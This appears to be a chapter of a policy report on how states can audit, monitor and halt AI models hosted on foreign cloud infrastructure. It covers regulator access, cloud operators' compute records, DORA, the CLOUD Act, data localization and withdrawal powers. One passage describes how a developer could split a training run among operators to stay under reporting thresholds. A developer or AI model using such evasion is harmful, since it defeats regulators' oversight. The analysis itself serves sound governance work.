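
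### Would more data centres have helped?

More domestic compute would probably have done very little to help AISI test Mythos 5.1. Query access works over an ordinary internet connection, so AISI could have tested the model from an office with no accelerators, but it lacked Anthropic's permission. Domestic accelerators also cannot run a model whose weights the developer keeps in California. The EU also lacked permission in April, although European countries host many cloud regions with AI chips.

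A secure facility might have given ENISA earlier access to the model, if the obstacle in June was the lack of a safe place to use it. Tests that need the model's weights would also go better on machines the regulator controls, because the developer could not watch the tests. A few well-guarded servers and people who know how to use them would be enough for both purposes. A government could set this up without replacing any foreign cloud operators, and could easily neglect to do so even if it had enormous national data centres.

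The best argument for hosting more compute is that a state could then require the audit before training that Lehdonvirta and colleagues propose, which would let it act before a model is released. The EU lacked this power in the Mythos dispute. But a developer that disliked the requirement could train elsewhere, so the rule would work best for a state whose electricity or chips the developer could not easily replace, or for several states acting together.

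Having a leading AI developer of its own would have helped the EU more. Schaefer notes that Mistral lags far behind the American companies in model development and capital, so the EU had no domestic model comparable to Mythos to test. But a government that owns or sponsors its only advanced developer would be auditing its own investment.

### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

The United States once had similar trouble inspecting foreign firms. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, including foreign accounting firms. More than 200 Chinese companies had such listings, and their auditors' working papers were in mainland China and Hong Kong. Chinese law barred the auditors from giving the papers to foreign regulators without government approval, so the board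 could not fully inspect them for well over a decade.

In December 2020 the United States enacted the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required US regulators to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. A year later the board determined that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. Chinese companies audited by those firms therefore faced a trading ban as early as 2024.

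In August 2022, China and the United States signed an agreement that let the board choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete working papers and interview staff. Between September and November, more than 30 of the board's people spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits it examined and in three of the four PwC audits.

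The United States won this access without owning the buildings or computers that held the papers. It had a market that the Chinese companies valued, a law with a fixed deadline, and inspectors ready to travel once they were allowed in. The case is strong evidence that a regulator can audit what is on infrastructure it does not control. It also shows how a government can overcome another government's resistance, which is the part of the Mythos dispute that the AI Act handles least well.

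The case is weaker evidence that the EU could do the same with AI models. The threat of a trading ban fell mainly on Chinese companies and their investors, although some of those investors were American. If the EU shut out an AI developer, European hospitals, banks and tax offices would lose a tool they use every day. Some suppliers may also prefer to leave, as five large Chinese state-owned companies did when they announced in August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, that they would give up their New York listings. The weights of a leading model are also worth stealing immediately, whereas working papers become less sensitive with age.

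Threatening to restrict market access is also hard to target at a model that is not on the market. Anthropic never put Mythos on general sale, so the EU could not have punished the company by closing the European market to Mythos alone. It could have threatened to restrict Anthropic's other products, or fined the whole company if the Act applied, but each step would need a legal basis, which Anthropic could contest.

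A mid-sized state has less leverage, and its leverage is greatest before the tax authority signs a contract and begins to rely on the model. Before signing, the state can insist on query access for its regulator, a fixed version of the model and advance notice of updates.

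## What foreign cloud operators can record, report and enforce

A regulator that doubts a developer's claims about its model can also question the company whose machines run the model. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud operators act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks help governments fight money laundering. Banks must identify their customers, keep records, investigate suspicious transactions and sometimes refuse service. Cloud operators would do the same for the few customers who rent enough accelerators to train or run the most advanced models.

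Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, operators would keep records of who used how much compute, check developers' claims against them, and enforce rules by refusing, slowing or ending a customer's access. An operator could, for example, hold back a large block of accelerators until the developer proves that it has told the government about its training run. Operators would also protect models from theft, as they already do to some extent.

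### What an operator can see

Operators already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance. Heim and colleagues studied operators' privacy policies and interviewed six of the companies to find out what they record and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Data | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Often, with false details |
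| Number of accelerators and hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly, if at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training or inference | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| How busy each accelerator is | Roughly how much computation the customer did | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, data and settings | What the model is and what it is for | Operators normally do not look at these |

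The operator in the tax authority's case could tell the data-protection regulator that certain accelerators were busy every night in March, but not whether they were scoring tax returns or translating letters, let alone why the model flagged a particular taxpayer. If the authority buys access from the developer, and the developer rents the machines, the operator may not even know that the authority uses them. Its records would therefore add little to an audit of the model's behaviour. They are more useful for checking what a developer says about training.

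Even telling training from inference takes some guesswork. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of accelerators steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little contact with the internet. In one line of research, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs sorted AI jobs into ten types with 95% accuracy. But the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers are more varied.

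An error rate of 5% may also be too high. Suppose an operator has 1,000 large jobs, and ten are training runs that customers should have reported. Software that wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs would raise about 50 false alarms. The operator would have to question all of those customers before reporting anything to a regulator.

Training methods also change. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and the developer's software adjusts the model's weights according to how good the answers are, so the part of training that generates answers looks like inference.

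Confidential computing could let operators verify more without reading customers' code. Some accelerators, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area that could, for example, let a customer prove that it ran a particular safety test while keeping everything else secret. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. A regulator that relied on them would need less trust in the foreign operator but more in the chip's designer, which is usually an American company.

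### Spotting a training run in the billing records

A cloud operator can more easily measure how much computation a customer could have done than find out what it was for. This measurement is useful because some rules depend on the amount. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold or learning that it will. Requests for information under Article 91 also go to the developer, so an operator's records would give the Commission a second source.

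The estimate needs the number of accelerators, their top speed, the time, and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 accelerators that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, about as many as an H100, and achieves 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

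The operator can find everything except the utilisation in its billing records. Since utilisation cannot exceed 100%, the developer needs at least eleven and a half days to reach the threshold on these machines. A regulator could ignore a three-day rental of this size without knowing anything about the work, but would have good reason to ask questions about a rental that lasted a month. The bill wouldn't prove that a reportable run had taken place, because the customer might have trained several smaller models or used the chips to run a model for the public.

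The result also depends on the speed assumed for each chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take 90 days on about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. If each chip is assumed to perform 10^15 operations per second, the same run would take only 57 days. The same chip works faster with less precise numbers, so a reporting rule would have to specify which speed operators should use.

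A developer could try to avoid attention by training a model partly with one operator and then moving it to another. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators record the rate of computation as well as the total, since a customer using 10,000 accelerators would be noticeable from the first day. They also argue that each new generation of models takes about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above what current models use, a developer training a next-generation model would have to split the work among more than ten operators to stay below the threshold with each one.

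That argument does not work for the EU's threshold, which leading models passed years ago. A developer could split a run of 2 × 10^25 operations among three operators, and each would handle less than the threshold. Such splitting matters mainly for smaller or secretive developers, since the makers of the most advanced models could hardly claim to be below the threshold.

Oversight is harder when a developer owns its data centres. Google builds models and operates a cloud, so a report from its cloud division about its own training would be little better than the developer's own declaration. Heim and colleagues raise similar concerns about operators with close financial ties to developers, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They recommend whistleblower protections and, where necessary, direct inspections.

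### A few operators or thousands of sites

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made an early case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). One of their reasons was that supply is concentrated in a few companies. A regulator can get to know the staff and record systems of five operators, but not those of thousands of separate sites. Heim and colleagues point out that there are far fewer companies able to supply compute for the most advanced AI than there are banks.

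On this view, dependence on hyperscalers can help a host state oversee AI. If its ministries, hospitals and tax authority all rent from the same three companies, rules for those three would cover most of the public sector's AI. If the state replaced them with forty small domestic operators, it would have clearer authority over each one but many more companies to inspect.

The usual reply is that an operator answers first to its home state, so most of the gain could go there. For most foreign-run compute outside China, that state is the United States. Richardson and colleagues write that American operators may be the US government's second most far-reaching means of influencing AI development abroad, after export controls. Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to misuse whatever access an oversight scheme gives them, and a home government may also demand customers' data.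 The companies could gain influence too. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports researchers' concern that the EU increasingly treats large technology companies as partners in regulation, which could give them more say over how the rules work.

This reply is more convincing for enforcement than for record keeping. An operator can give two governments the same billing records without either losing anything, but it can't keep a customer's machines running for one government and switch them off for the other. The host state also needs a law that entitles it to the records, and without one it may get nothing even from domestic operators.

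### The US plan to identify cloud customers

The United States nearly adopted a system in which cloud operators would have reported only to the US government. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. According to National Law Review, these companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted access for particular foreign customers or for all foreign customers in a given jurisdiction.

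Operators could not have escaped the reporting duty by ignoring the signs of such training, because it would have applied whenever they were aware of a high probability that the training was taking place, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Heim and colleagues give the threshold in the executive order behind this duty as 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's.

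If a Brazilian developer had trained such a model on an American operator's machines in São Paulo, the US government would have received a report that the rule gave Brazil no right to see. American developers, by contrast, had to report their large runs to their own government. Heim and colleagues propose that, for customers in allied countries, the operator report to the customer's government, which would share some of the information with the United States. Under that arrangement, Brazil would receive the report about its own developer but might still not learn of a foreign developer training a model in São Paulo.

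The rule seems never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal, which Justia (2024) reproduces, relies on Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, and Executive Order 14110, from October 2023. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the later order, which had called for the duty to report AI training. The duty to identify customers also rests on the earlier order, which he had signed at the end of his first term, so the Commerce Department could still revive that part.

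For now, the home state's advantage is mostly potential. American operators know a good deal about their large foreign customers, but they appear to have no general duty to report those customers' training runs to anyone.

### Spreading compute and checking international agreements

Concentration of compute may matter more for agreements between states. Suppose governments agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10^26 operations before outsiders had reviewed the plan. If only a few operators could supply that much compute, inspectors could focus on their records. Each large national data centre would add a site to inspect and a government whose permission the inspectors might need. It would also make it easier for a developer to split a training run among several operators.

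Small national clusters would not be much of a threat. About 3,200 accelerators of the kind in the 29-day example could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. Eleven such clusters could share a run of 10^26 operations and each stay below 10^25, but if they took turns, they would need about two and a half years. To work at the same time, they would have to exchange large amounts of data over long distances, which is slow. Verification would become much harder if many countries built clusters ten or twenty times as large.

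The political effect could come sooner. Heim and colleagues note that India, Japan and the United Kingdom are exploring ways to build more of their own compute, and suggest that this self-reliance could make governments less interested in common rules. Some states might also offer looser rules to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues suggest a body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates countries' rules against money laundering.

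Concentrating compute makes an agreement easier to verify only if the countries that have the compute accept outside inspectors. Most compute is in the United States, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to rely on American officials' word about American operators. Countries without much compute have little to offer in exchange for inspection access. Spreading compute across more countries would therefore make verification more laborious, but the biggest obstacle, getting the countries with the compute to accept inspectors, already exists.

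### How EU supervisors inspect foreign operators

An operator's records are useful only if someone can check the operator. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to the financial sector since January 2025, shows how a host jurisdiction can check a foreign company. Banks and insurers rent so much of their technology that a failure at one supplier could disrupt many of them at once, and few banks could properly inspect a supplier like Amazon on their own. DORA lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities inspect such suppliers on behalf of the whole sector.

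ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the European Supervisory Authorities started with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts. They assessed each supplier by how much damage its failure would do, how important the firms relying on it are, whether those firms use it for critical work, and how easily the firms could switch to another supplier. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) reports that the list also includes data-centre companies, network providers and makers of specialised financial technology.

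Each designated supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer, which can demand information, investigate, enter the supplier's premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to provide information or allow an inspection, the overseer can charge it a penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. The total is at most about 0.5% of annual turnover, compared with a maximum of 3% under the AI Act.

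Suppliers may reject a recommendation if they explain why. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend or end their use of a supplier's service. This would hurt the supplier much more than the daily penalties would, but it would also hurt the banks.

DORA also gives the overseer a company in the EU to deal with. Financial firms may use a designated supplier from outside the EU only if it has set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. For foreign suppliers on the first list, that period ended in November 2026. The subsidiary need not own the data centres, and the supplier may still serve European banks from machines abroad. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that the list includes some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

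Article 36 allows the overseer to inspect sites abroad, but only if it cannot get what it needs from the subsidiary or from premises in the EU. The inspection must be necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms. The supplier must consent, and the foreign government must be notified and not object. Amazon or the US government could therefore block an inspection in Virginia, but neither can veto one in Dublin. If the overseer cannot inspect a site abroad, it has to work from the documents it has.

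The veto depends on where the machines are, not who owns them, since a French supplier's data centre in Virginia would fall under the same article. At least for inspections, a state gains more from having the machines on its territory than from replacing the foreign company that runs them.

It is too early to know how well this works. The authorities do not appear to have published findings from any inspection of the 19 suppliers. They have published incident reports from financial firms, which recorded 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*, nearly a third of these began with failures at outside suppliers. This share supports inspecting suppliers, but it doesn't show that the inspections uncover problems or that suppliers fix them.

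A mid-sized state could copy DORA's procedure but not the EU's bargaining power, so it might do better to cooperate with larger regulators. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that the EU authorities and their British counterparts signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialised AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. Designation would let inspectors examine whether a bank could keep working if its AI supplier failed. It would not make them responsible for checking whether the bank's model treats borrowers fairly, and it would not cover the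 tax authority.

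## Data localization and laws that reach across borders

The EU's financial overseers can inspect a supplier's machines more easily in Dublin than in Virginia. Many governments want a similar advantage with data, so they pass localization laws, which require companies to store or process certain data inside the country. Such a law can aim to stop foreign governments from reading the data, to ensure that the country's own regulators can read it, or both.

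### Data, logs, weights and machines

Suppose a tax authority's model wrongly flagged a taxpayer, and the data-protection regulator wants to know why. The regulator needs the tax return the model scored and the log of the system's inputs, outputs and model version. If it can also query that version, it can rerun the return, changing one entry at a time to see what raises the score. It needs the weights only to look inside the model or retrain it. It hardly needs the original machines, because the model gives much the same answers no matter whose accelerators it runs on.

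A localization law may cover only some of an AI system's data, weights and logs. A law on taxpayers' personal data, for example, would keep tax returns in the country, but the weights and some of the logs could stay abroad. Since the tax authority already has the returns, a duty to keep the logs for five years and hand them over on request would probably help the regulator more than a duty to store the returns locally.

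In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) distinguish data localization from data sovereignty. Localization determines where data are stored, but foreign companies may still access and manage them. They accept that localization may help with regulatory oversight, but it still leaves the country dependent on foreign cloud services and ready-made models.

### How an order under the CLOUD Act works

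Storing data locally does not put it beyond the reach of US courts, mainly because of the CLOUD Act. The Act lets US authorities order providers of electronic communications or remote computing services to preserve or disclose customer data in their "possession, custody or control", even if the data are stored outside the United States (Richard, 2025, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, a report to the French Senate). These providers include cloud operators, and probably also developers that run models for their customers.

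A company possesses the data on its own disks and has custody of data it keeps for someone else. Control is broader and can include data the company is able to get from another company, such as a foreign subsidiary. An American operator therefore cannot escape an order just by putting a French subsidiary in charge of its Paris data centre. Richard adds that the Act can also apply to non-American companies with American customers, so switching to a French operator that sells in the United States may not remove the risk entirely.

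Imagine that US prosecutors suspect an American of hiding income in the example state and want the person's tax file.

1. The prosecutors must convince an American judge that there is probable cause to believe the file contains evidence of a crime under US jurisdiction.
2. The judge issues a warrant to the cloud operator, not to the tax authority.
3. The operator checks whether it can get the data. It may ask the prosecutors to approach the tax authority instead.
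4. The operator can ask a court to cancel or narrow the order because it is too broad or conflicts with another country's law. American courts weigh such conflicts under a principle called comity, or respect for other states' laws and interests. The Act also creates a specific right to object, but only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the conflicting law belongs to a government that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States.
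5. If the operator loses, it must hand over the data or break US law.

Handing over the data may break EU law. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records a May 2026 hearing at which French legislators asked the American hyperscalers Google, Microsoft and Amazon whether they would have to obey an order once a judge had confirmed it. Google's representative said the company cooperates with judges, whether they are American, French or Chilean. Microsoft and Amazon talked about contesting orders and technical barriers.

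US intelligence agencies can also collect foreigners' data from American cloud companies without a warrant under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), even when the servers are abroad.

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is much vaguer. Article 7 requires citizens and companies to support, assist and cooperate with the intelligence services, and Article 10 lets those services use the means they need inside and outside the country. Neither article, as Richard quotes them, mentions a judge or a suspected crime. A French Senate inquiry into TikTok raised the concern that together the articles could lead Chinese companies to hand over foreigners' personal data. This concern rests on a reading of the law, not on evidence that companies have done so, but a customer would have little chance of finding out if they had. Malaysia hosts both American and Chinese operators,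 and Huynh points out that this could expose data there to both countries' laws.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to foreign authorities without the French authorities' consent. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he answered, according to the Sénat's *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that he also said no European company or public body had been affected so far.

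The answer attracted attention, but no American company could honestly have given a different one, since none can promise to disobey American courts. The frequency of disclosures is more useful to know, and *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026) gives figures for it from the companies' own transparency reports.

In the second half of 2025, Microsoft received 5,587 requests from the US government for information about users. It handed over content, such as emails and documents, in 16% of cases, and only metadata, such as activity logs, in 59%. About 2% of the requests (115) sought content stored outside the United States. Microsoft disclosed companies' content stored abroad in response to three warrants, and one of those companies was European. In the first half of the year, it had disclosed the content of five non-American companies,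 one of them European. The president of Microsoft France testified in 2026 that the company had never given a French public body's data to a foreign authority. Amazon said it had not given the US government any company or government content stored outside the United States.

So criminal warrants rarely seem to expose European organisations' content. But the statements about European customers leave out metadata, private individuals and intelligence requests, and Chatelain notes that nobody can verify the statements. Google reported fewer than 500 FISA requests for content in the first half of 2025, but they covered at least 177,500 accounts worldwide. If a US agency had obtained the activity logs of the tax authority's model, the published figures would not show it.

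### Whether the regulator can still reach the data

An operator that obeys a CLOUD Act order hands over a copy of the data, so the tax authority still has the returns and the regulator can still demand them. The Act therefore threatens confidentiality much more than oversight.

Foreign access to data could affect oversight if a regulator kept its case files in an American company's cloud. The US government might then learn that the regulator was preparing a case against an American developer, and put pressure on the regulator's government before the case opened. It would be unlikely to get such files through a criminal warrant, but its intelligence agencies might be interested in them.

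Regulators usually lose access to data for reasons other than where it is stored. The company may have no staff or property in the country, or a foreign law may forbid it to hand over records, as Chinese law did with the working papers that American audit inspectors wanted. Without these obstacles, distance may not matter much. At the Assemblée nationale hearing, Google's representative said that the company receives nearly 15,000 requests a year from French authorities and answers 80% of them. He blamed the rest on deleted content, closed accounts and badly worded requests. The EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation, its counterpart to the CLOUD Act, lets a member state's authorities order a cloud provider to produce electronic evidence wherever it is stored.

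Google's figures are self-reported, and a request for someone's account records is much simpler than an audit of an AI system. But the figures suggest that a government can get data from a foreign company without first making it move the data into the country.

Local storage is most useful against a company that refuses to cooperate. Police can enter a data centre in their own country and take the disks, even if the company or its home government objects. But if the company has encrypted the disks and keeps the key abroad, the police cannot read the data.

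### India's payments rule

India's central bank adopted localization to improve supervision. In April 2018 it observed that some payment companies did not store their data in India, and decided that it needed "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, including data held by the companies' contractors. The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) gave the companies six months to store all their payment data, including the full details of every transaction, only in India. For transactions partly carried out abroad, they could also keep data on the foreign part in that country. The companies had to report compliance by 15 October and submit a board-approved audit report by the end of the year. The auditor had to be on a list kept by CERT-In, India's cybersecurity response team.

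The companies had trouble applying the rule, and in June 2019 the bank published answers to their questions, according to AZB & Partners' *RBI Clarification on the circular on storage of payment system data* (2019). The answers, also titled *Storage of Payment System Data*, allow companies to process payments abroad, but the companies must then delete the foreign copy and bring the data back to India within 24 hours or one business day, whichever is earlier.

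The bank enforced the rule in 2021 by barring American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new domestic customers because they had not complied. Existing customers could keep using their cards. The bank lifted the last ban in August 2022, once it was satisfied that American Express was complying. India thus made three American companies change where they kept their data, although it owned none of their networks.

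What supervisors gained is less clear. They can now demand records from a system on Indian territory, which should be quicker than waiting for a foreign office and leaves less room for a foreign government to interfere. But neither the circular nor the answers mention an investigation that failed because the data were abroad. The bank's leverage came from its power to keep the card networks from growing in a very large market, which it had before any data moved. It could have used that power to demand remote access to servers in other countries.

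A supervisor can have good reasons to want data within its jurisdiction even if they are no safer there. Critics have mostly attacked a different argument, that localization makes data more secure. The Wire's *Unpacking RBI's Quest to Have All Payment Data Stored* calls it "utterly false" that data are safer in one place than another, and it may be right.

A rule like India's would give an AI auditor only part of what it needs. Suppose a card network runs a fraud-detection model in Singapore, and the model blocks too many payments from one Indian state. A supervisor auditing the model would find the transactions in India, but the weights could remain in Singapore, and it is unclear whether the rule would cover the logs of the model's scores. The supervisor would still need the company's help to find out why the model blocked the payments.

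India's rule could also make oversight harder for other countries. Companies may share payment data with a foreign regulator only if the Reserve Bank of India approves. If every country adopted such a rule, a regulator investigating an international payment system might need approval from a dozen authorities to see all the records.

### What localization costs

Richard cites an estimate by France's national audit office that hosting with SecNumCloud, the French state's security certification for clouds, costs 25% to 40% more than the same supplier's uncertified service. This is the best French figure for the cost of data localization, but the certification also sets conditions on security and ownership, so a rule about location alone should cost less. France's competition authority warned that the investment needed to qualify could drive young European companies out of the market.

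Whyman argues more broadly in *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* that restrictive controls on cloud services raise costs and slow growth without making the technology more secure. Whyman mainly criticises demands for full operational control and local ownership, which go well beyond local storage. The argument therefore matters more for governments that hope to fix localization's weaknesses by adding such demands.

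Keeping all data inside a country can also be dangerous. Amazon's representative told the National Assembly that in the hours after Russia invaded in February 2022, the company helped Ukraine secure more than ten petabytes of data from 42 government authorities. This put the data out of range of Russian strikes. A government that had strictly obeyed a localization rule could have lost its records if strikes destroyed the buildings that held them.

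A state could avoid much of this cost and still have the data it needs for oversight by requiring companies to keep a readable copy at home and letting them keep others abroad. The regulator can work from the local copy, and deleting the foreign copies does not improve its access. Deleting them also does not keep the data from US courts if an American company operates the machines that hold the local copy.

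### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. An operator that holds the key can unscramble the data when a court orders it to, so many operators let customers hold their own keys. Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, lets customers keep keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). If the tax authority held its own keys this way, Microsoft could give US prosecutors only scrambled versions of the tax returns it stores.

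Customer-held keys can protect an archive almost completely, but the protection weakens when an AI system processes the data, which it must do to be useful. A language model cannot normally score a tax return that it cannot read, so each night the tax authority has to release the key to the machines in the data centre. While the accelerators process the readable returns, someone with full control of the machines could copy those returns.

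Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by decrypting data only in a protected area of the chip. The president of Microsoft France told a National Assembly inquiry that technical and legal protections together reduce the chance of disclosure to practically nothing. But Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told the same inquiry that customers still have to trust the operator because the technology is not yet reliable or widely applicable enough. Strubel is the more credible witness because he has no cloud service to sell, although his agency runs the SecNumCloud scheme, which would matter less if the technology worked.

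The legal position is also uncertain. Amazon's representative argued that a company can be made to hand over only data it can technically access, but Chatelain cites a journalist's view that US courts can order a company to modify its systems to allow access. Microsoft and Amazon have promised compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. Meinhardt and colleagues see such promises as an implicit admission that technical controls do not remove US jurisdiction.

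Encryption can also keep out the host state's regulator, so for an audit, who holds the key matters more than where the data is stored. When the tax authority holds the key, the regulator can order it to decrypt the returns. But if the foreign developer holds the key to the model's logs, the operator's local data centre can't provide readable copies, and the regulator has to go back to the developer.

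### Data embassies

Some host states are willing to give up jurisdiction over a data centre on their soil. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data centre physically in one country but under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed to create the first one in 2017.

Saudi Arabia hopes to attract foreign governments and companies with the same idea. In April 2025 its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would create three types of hub and allow data centres to host a foreign entity's data, applications and services under a foreign country's laws (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). In one type, the Private Hub, a foreign government, or "Guest Country", would be the sole operator (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft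 Global AI Hub Law*, 2025). The public consultation ended in May 2025, but the law was still a draft under review in June 2026 (Across Africa News, *The Data Sovereignty Paradox*, 2026).

If the law passed, the example state could run its tax model near Riyadh under its own law, on machines it had no room or electricity for at home. Its practical control would be weaker than its legal authority, because the building would depend on Saudi power lines and the state's inspectors would need Saudi visas. If the state hired an American company to run the machines, the CLOUD Act would apply to that company in Riyadh as it does in Paris.

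Saudi Arabia would take on the opposite problem. If a model in the hub harmed people in Saudi Arabia, a Saudi regulator might need a foreign government's permission to inspect machines in its own country.

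## Stopping an AI system that runs on foreign infrastructure

Suppose the data-protection regulator has found that the tax authority's model flags the wrong people, and a court agrees that the scoring has to stop. The state can act at the tax authority, at the data centre, at the American developer, or on the network.

| Where the state acts | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic deployer | That organisation's use of the model | The model, and everyone else's use of it |
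| Data centre on its soil | The copies of the model on those machines | Copies in other countries, which may take over the work |
| Foreign developer | Service to one customer, one country or the whole world, depending on what the developer does | Any weights that other people have already downloaded |
| Network | Most ordinary users' access from inside the country | The model, all use abroad, and access by people who get round the block |

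The deployer is the easiest to stop. If a court orders the tax authority to stop using the model, the authority can do so the same afternoon, without help from any American company or official. Stopping every bank and hospital that uses the model takes longer, because the regulator first has to identify them.

An order to the data centre may achieve less, although it sounds more decisive. The police can make the operator's local staff suspend the developer's account, or the state can cut off the electricity. But if the developer also runs the model in a neighbouring country, its software can send the returns there, and the inspectors might notice only a slight delay.

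Only the developer can switch off a closed model everywhere, since it controls the weights. The developer's home government can order it to act, as the US government did in June 2026 when it briefly cut foreign users off from two Claude models. Other governments have to persuade the developer or penalize it for refusing.

Internet providers can block a service's addresses, and app stores can remove its app. Users can get round an address block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country so that they appear to be there.

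### Taking a model off the European market

The EU's main power to stop a general-purpose model works through the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the AI Act's text as of July 2026, the Commission may request measures from a developer where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask the developer to comply with its basic duties under the Act, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. The article does not make this request conditional on an evaluation, so the Commission could act on other evidence.

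The Commission's power to request measures under Article 93 is stronger than the word "request" suggests. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes such requests as a way to enforce developers' obligations, and a developer that ignores one can face the same fine as one that refuses an evaluation. But the developer still has to carry out the measure, because Article 93 doesn't give the Commission the means to do so itself.

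Under the Act, a company makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model commercially for others to use or distribute in the EU, even for free (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). A restriction might limit the model to approved customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also involves getting the product back from customers who already have it, or disabling it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it is less clear what recalling a model would involve.

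Suppose the European Commission asks an American developer to withdraw a model. The developer closes its European accounts, and European cloud customers can no longer select the model. A hospital in Milan loses access, but users in Chicago and São Paulo can still use the model, as can the developer's own researchers. Arguably, the model could stay on machines in Dublin if they served only customers outside the EU.

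A French model would also remain available abroad after a withdrawal. But its developer's staff, offices and perhaps machines would be in France, where the police could enforce a court order under some other law. Having the developer at home is an advantage only if that law allows a complete shutdown.

Article 93 is also slow for an emergency power. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Developers also have a right to be heard, which normally takes at least ten working days, although the Commission can skip this in urgent cases. By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have used Article 93 against anyone, so the best evidence about halts comes from other laws.

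### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, millions of people downloaded a chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On 28 January, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind it for information. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that EU data-protection law did not apply to them.

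When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone from the Apple and Google stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. New users had trouble registering, but the explanation given on the site was cyberattacks. The Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as they received the order. It also opened an investigation, which was announced the same day in Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

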